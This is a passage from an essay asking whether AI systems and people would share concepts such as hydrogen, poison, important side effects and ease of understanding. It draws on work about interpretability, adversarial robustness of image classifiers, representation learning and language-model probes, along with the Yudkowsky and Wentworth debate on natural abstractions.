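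The memorising agent had the advantage as long as it faced nothing new, since it learned the same predictions 500 times faster. The agent with concepts had help that nature doesn't supply, because its designers gave it a layer with room for the variables. It would have had no reason to form a variable for mass if only one experiment had depended on mass, because the variable would then only have restated that experiment's result.

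### Agreement that breaks under small changes

Image classifiers show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Someone who knows how a classifier works can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people don't notice, and the classifier will label it a car. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) concludes that the classifier's categories and ours agree on most images but are not the same. Tests on ordinary photographs won't reveal the difference, so one has to search for the images where the categories disagree.

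They suggest that the mismatch arises partly because people see an object at many distances and degrees of blur, while a classifier learns from single sharp images. So they gave a classifier several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, each with some random noise and jitter. They also combined predictions from several layers, because an alteration that makes the final layer misclassify a picture of a dog often leaves earlier layers still responding to it as a dog.

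This seemed to work well. The classifier correctly labeled about 72 percent of altered pictures from a standard set with ten categories, and about 48 percent from a harder set with 100 categories. The alterations needed to fool it also began to make sense to people. To get it to label a picture "cat", one had to add something that looked like a cat.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of the improvement disappeared under stronger attacks. The defence had made effective alterations harder for standard attacks to find, but had not eliminated them. Using the published code, they reduced the classifier's accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on the first set and from 48 to 14 percent on the second. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 10 percent on the first set, with or without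 an attack.

Many of the alterations still looked meaningful to people, so using multiple resolutions does seem to have made the classifier's categories resemble ours in some respects. But Zhang and colleagues warn that this resemblance is not a reliable sign of robustness. Similarly, a network could agree with a chemist about whether every ordinary sample is hydrogen and still disagree about samples chosen to expose a difference between their categories.

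### Starting from raw measurements

Two studies from 2026 looked for familiar variables in networks that began with raw data, and reached nearly opposite results. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined large networks that had learned from video. About a third of the way through the layers, the accuracy of reading off whether a video showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing, jumped from near chance to between 85 and 95 percent. An object's direction of motion became readable at the same depth.

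A physics program would store the direction once and use it for both purposes. In these networks, the internal patterns for direction and for impossibility were almost unrelated, and changing a network's encoded direction required adjusting dozens of components together. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks represent physics in a distributed, task-specific form. By the definition used here, information about direction that serves only one purpose is not yet a concept. The evidence comes from only two tasks, though, and detecting an impossible event does not always require knowing direction, since one can notice that a ball has vanished without knowing which way it was rolling.

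Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, did recover familiar variables, by giving the network data from several different environments. In one experiment, the data were the movements of weights on groups of springs, some mostly stiff, some mostly loose and some mostly slowed by friction. The network was not given the stiffness or friction, and was trained only to identify which group a movement came from, using two internal numbers. These numbers came to correlate with stiffness and friction, at about 0.9 on average for the groups and 0.71 for a more general mixture of springs.

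The method also worked on simulated magnets. The network received a grid of 784 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, from either cold or hot samples. Its single internal number followed the magnets' overall alignment with a correlation of 0.985, including the sudden loss of alignment at a critical temperature.

Duffy and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, any two models of this kind that fit the data must contain the same variables, apart from their order, scale and starting point. Two variables require four environments. The proof rules out the arbitrary mixtures that Chen and colleagues found, and it is consistent with the earlier point that two minds need to encounter hydrogen under varied conditions to be sure of sharing the concept.

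But the choice of environments also determines which variables emerge. The springs differed in how far they swung and from what point, but the network did not need to represent either, because both varied in the same way in every group. The researchers had grouped the springs by stiffness and friction, so those variables distinguished the groups. *Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds in a different preference by looking for the most concise variables that capture the motion in a video. It extracts equations from the video by repeatedly proposing and revising them.

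The same approach might work for hydrogen. One could collect gas mixtures containing different amounts of hydrogen from places such as a volcano, a swamp and a tank of zinc and acid, and give a network only the mixtures' spectra, densities and reactions. The network could tell the places apart partly by their amount of hydrogen. But if the amounts of other gases always rose and fell with it, a variable for the whole mixture would work just as well.

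## Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

The boundary between hydrogen and helium doesn't depend on who draws it. A chemist, an alien and a neural network might disagree about whether hydrogen is worth naming, but a hydrogen nucleus has one proton and a helium nucleus has two, regardless of their interests. Many everyday concepts do depend on the interests of the mind that holds them, so the case for hydrogen as a shared concept doesn't automatically extend to them.

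A concept is *mind-dependent* if nobody could draw its boundary without facts about the goals or workings of the mind that uses it. One can test for this by writing down the steps for deciding whether something falls under the concept and checking whether any step refers to that mind. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says most people lack the skill of noticing such steps, because they "project the category boundary onto the environment".

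A mind's goals can explain why it has a concept without affecting the concept's boundary. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes wanting a model to predict particular data, which may not interest other minds, from wanting the model itself to have particular features. An engineer who studies hydrogen to fuel rockets has the first kind of goal. An airship company that stopped calling hydrogen flammable because the word hurt sales would have the second kind, and would be changing the boundary of "flammable" to suit it.

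In the test, other minds are part of the environment. An alien can investigate human goals like anything else, so a concept that is mind-dependent for us may not be for the alien.

### Six concepts

*Electron* passes the test easily. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, and nobody has to mention themselves to measure these.

Whether something is a *container* depends on what it has to hold and for how long. Once someone specifies both, measurements can settle the question. A sieve holds gravel but not water. A party balloon holds air for weeks, but one filled with hydrogen leaks enough in about a day to stop floating. People also use the word for things made to hold something, and in that sense it also depends on what the maker intended. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Unnatural Categories* similarly notes that people might call one of two identical objects a chair and the other a rock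 shaped like a chair, because someone carved only the first.

The essay's main example is *poison*. Nobody could tell which of hemlock, cyanide and carrots are poisonous just by looking at them; we have to ask what each does to a person. That question is still too broad, because a ton of carrots can crush someone to death, so the essay counts only deaths from disrupted metabolism, at doses too small to crush or choke anyone. A commenter objected that this makes water a poison. Several litres drunk quickly can kill an adult, but a fraction of a gram of cyanide is enough, so someone has to choose how small a lethal dose must be for a substance to count as a poison.

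Up to this point, the definition depends on human bodies but hardly on human goals. The essay then describes two hypothetical substances. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with hospital care. A biologist could predict the effects of both without calling either fatal. People call only the second fatal because they care much more about the brain than about a kidney. Arbital's *Value-laden*, an article on concepts that depend on human values, adds that people disagree about whether vodka is a poison even when they agree about what it does.

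Arbital's example is an *important side effect*. Suppose a cancer drug raises a patient's levels of a thyroid hormone and of serotonin by 5 percent each, and the extra serotonin noticeably changes the patient's mood. Most people would consider only the serotonin important, but measuring the patient's blood wouldn't show this. If a drug could affect 1,000 measurable quantities and people cared about ten of them, there would be about 3 × 10^23 possible lists of ten. Specifying the right list would take about 78 bits, and specifying how large a change in each quantity would matter would take more. "Any side effect" is a much simpler category, so Arbital suggests that it may be easier to ask an AI system to minimise all side effects and check with a person about those that remain.

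The concept *easy to understand* depends on how its user's mind works. A mathematician could find a proof easy that an alien with a poor memory finds hard, and both would be correct about how hard it is for them.

Anatomy determines whether most animals are *kosher*. A land animal is kosher if it chews the cud and has split hooves, so cows are kosher but pigs, which don't chew the cud, are not. An alien zoologist could apply this rule without knowing anything about Judaism. Kosher fish must have fins and scales, but rabbis disagree about swordfish, which lose their scales as they grow.

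### Caring about hydrogen for its own sake

A concept can pass the test in one mind and fail it in another. *Unnatural Categories* illustrates this with paperclips. Most people want paperclips only to hold paper together, so they can decide whether a doubtful object counts by trying it on some paper. An AI system that valued paperclips for their own sake could not settle cases this way. If its designers trained it on ordinary paperclips and never thought of molecular ones, it might fill the universe with paperclip-shaped molecules, and no experiment could determine whether the designers would have counted these as paperclips.

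The concept of hydrogen could also depend on the mind that holds it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have as many hydrogen atoms as possible. It has to decide whether to count deuterium, bare protons and the hydrogen in water. It also has to decide about antihydrogen, which has an antiproton and a positron, and muonium, in which an electron is bound to a particle about a ninth as heavy as a proton. Muonium behaves chemically like a very light isotope of hydrogen. A chemist can include it when studying reactions and exclude it when counting protons without any problem, but the agent needs a single rule for what to count, and physics doesn't determine one.

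So a mind's goals can affect what it counts as hydrogen, but only in rare cases such as muonium. Two minds that use the concept for prediction can describe muonium accurately without deciding whether to call it hydrogen.

### Yudkowsky in 2022 and 2024

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be disastrous, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the same concepts as people and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He added that very little inside the language model GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking.

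In a 2024 post, Wentworth interpreted this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied with a more graded view, which allowed for distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about what one can do with things than about what an AI only has to predict, and the least about concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, an AI might not have anything like effort, and so might have no general concept of "easy to understand". It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them. But he also thought the concept might be general enough for the AI to have an equivalent.

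Commenter Martin Randall called the difference between the two statements stark and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind. But Randall cautioned that Yudkowsky had described the list as individual rants and wasn't particularly happy with it, and that the reply was a quick contribution to a conversation. Randall also noted that Yudkowsky didn't say he was changing his view, as one might expect if he was.

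Another item in *AGI Ruin* suggests that his view changed little. It claims that there is roughly one answer to what the environment is really like, because a mind with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions and reality corrects them. Reality does not correct goals in this way. So the 2022 list already contained a reason to expect minds to agree about electrons more than about values. But "utterly alien" was a much stronger description than this reason supports, so the later statement is at least a substantial change of emphasis.

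Commenters also disagreed about which concepts depend on the user. One said that "easy to understand" and "appealing" do, but "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" don't. Randall objected that a Catholic priest might say that a couple whose marriage was annulled were never married, while someone else might say that they were married and then divorced. As with containers, the disagreement mostly disappears if the priest and the other person specify whether they mean marriage under church law or civil law.

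### Predicting with a concept and living by it

About a year and a half after the exchange, Wentworth replied that an AI obviously wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. He thought, though not confidently, that it might still need the concept of "easy for a human to understand" to predict what people do, such as which books they finish. His main point was that a mind can have one of our concepts about ourselves and use it very differently, so our intuitions about how people use the concept are a poor guide to what that mind will do.

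Suppose an anthropologist lives next door to an observant Jewish family. After a few years she can predict almost everything they will buy, cook and refuse, though she eats bacon herself. She sorts foods as they do and draws nearly all the same inferences, so by the working test she shares their concept of kosher. But the family also uses the concept to decide what to eat, and she doesn't.

The concept of hydrogen leaves much less room for this kind of difference. Someone who knows that a flask contains hydrogen can predict that it will explode near a flame, but whether to light the flame depends on what they want. Unlike hydrogen, the concepts "important" and "poison" usually include a recommendation about how to act, so two minds could agree about every prediction and still disagree about what they themselves should do.

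In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that having a concept can make a mind more likely to be guided by it. Evolution could not make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and probably acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, when their motivations can still form around them. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, and he still expects AI systems' motivations to be somewhat alien. Researchers have found many human concepts inside these systems, but he points out that this sample is biased, because researchers are more likely to notice concepts they recognise.

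### Could an outsider learn human values?

Human values are facts about people, and so part of the world. One commenter on Wentworth's post expected to be able to learn, without introspection, what an intelligent alien species valued and found easy to understand. Another, Lucius Bushnaq, argued that any efficient model of a world full of people would include their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they do. Even values that people fail to live up to can help predict their behavior, just as knowing the right answer to a math problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

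This objection is largely correct. For any outsider with enough evidence about people, mind-dependent concepts become ordinary ones. But an alien that had never encountered people would have no reason to form the concept of a side effect that was important to humans, even though it could discover hydrogen from starlight.

Learning a value-laden concept from a limited set of examples is also risky. In an example from Arbital, programmers teach a system the concept of a person by showing it that Alice and Bob are people and that rocks and shoes aren't. They never mention a brain frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By most physical measures that brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the system may classify it as a non-person. People would worry about harming the brain because of what might happen if someone revived it, but the original examples didn't involve that consideration.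 Data about what people care about might fix the mistake, though more data about frozen brains wouldn't, and people often disagree about such cases.

In the comments on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Unnatural Categories*, torekp objected to dividing categories into natural and unnatural. If a natural category is one that every rational being must use, there are probably none. But if it only has to be recognisable in principle, every useful category is natural, because an outsider could construct it from facts about the agent who uses it.

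### Evidence from language models

If Yudkowsky's order is right, AI systems should match people best on things, less well on actions, and worst on concepts about the mind itself. The available evidence is mixed. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words were rated on 18 scales, such as how pleasant each word is or how strongly people associate it with moving their legs.

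| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and bodily movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

These are median correlations with human ratings. The weaker match on movement fits Yudkowsky's order, but the strong match on emotion does not. Both models' ratings of how good or bad a word's meaning is correlated above 0.90 with people's ratings. The models probably match people better on emotion than on movement because people write a great deal about what they like and much less about which muscles they use. The ratings also test only whether a model can predict human judgements, not whether those judgements guide anything it does.

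Other comparisons find a larger gap. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) examined how people and 21 models connect abstract concepts with kinds of experience, such as sensation and social life. Even the best models correlated with people at only about 0.37 on average, compared with 0.92 between people. The models agreed more with one another than with people, so their shared training may have given them common associations that differ from ours.

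Research on the concept "easy" is the closest anyone has come to directly testing Yudkowsky's example. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics contest for secondary school students. The students' results showed how hard people found each problem. The researchers then used linear probes to test whether language models, before beginning to answer, represented how hard a problem was for people and how likely the model itself was to solve it.

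The probes predicted human difficulty well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. A simple program that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of that information is in the wording. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers estimated success from only five attempts per problem, and such noisy estimates are hard for any probe to predict. But human difficulty was still easier to predict for the smaller models, where they used 50 attempts.

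When the researchers let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its difficulties became less like people's. Yet it still wrote more on problems that people found hard, even those it could reliably solve. Perhaps it learned this from human solutions, which tend to be longer for harder problems. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) had already found that how hard people find a problem could influence a model's behaviour. When they shifted a small model's internal values towards "easy", it wrote shorter answers and got more of them right.

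These models therefore have something like the human concept of difficulty, and it probably affects how they work, which counts against the idea that an AI would lack such a concept entirely. But this model spent longer on what other minds found hard, rather than on what it found hard itself, as people do, and that supports Wentworth's point. As with hydrogen, models trained on human writing are weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

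### From electrons to ease

Capable minds with good evidence about both matter and people are probably most likely to share the concepts of electrons and hydrogen atoms, followed by containers, poison, important side effects, and ease of understanding, in that order.

Electrons rank ahead of containers as shared concepts because every mind can draw the boundary of what counts as an electron in the same place without adding details. The physics is well established, but the ranking applies only to minds with advanced instruments, since people used pots for thousands of years before anyone discovered the electron.

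The step from containers to poison has moderate support. An alien would probably have a concept of substances that harm its own body, but its list of them would differ from ours. Oxygen, which we need, kills some bacteria. The alien could learn our list by studying human biology, except for cases like vodka, where what counts as poison depends on which harms people object to.

The argument is strongest for the next step, to important side effects. Chemistry and biology alone cannot determine which effects people care about, so a mind also needs evidence about people. How much evidence it would need is unknown.

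The weakest step is placing ease of understanding last, which rests mainly on Yudkowsky's reasoning. The experiments on difficulty suggest that a mind trained on human writing can learn our version of the concept quite easily. A mind with a different origin might have a version based on its own abilities, or none.

The place of kosher in this order depends on what the mind has encountered. A mind that had studied observant Jews could learn the rule for land animals in a minute, but one that had never encountered people would be less likely to form the concept than almost any other on the list.
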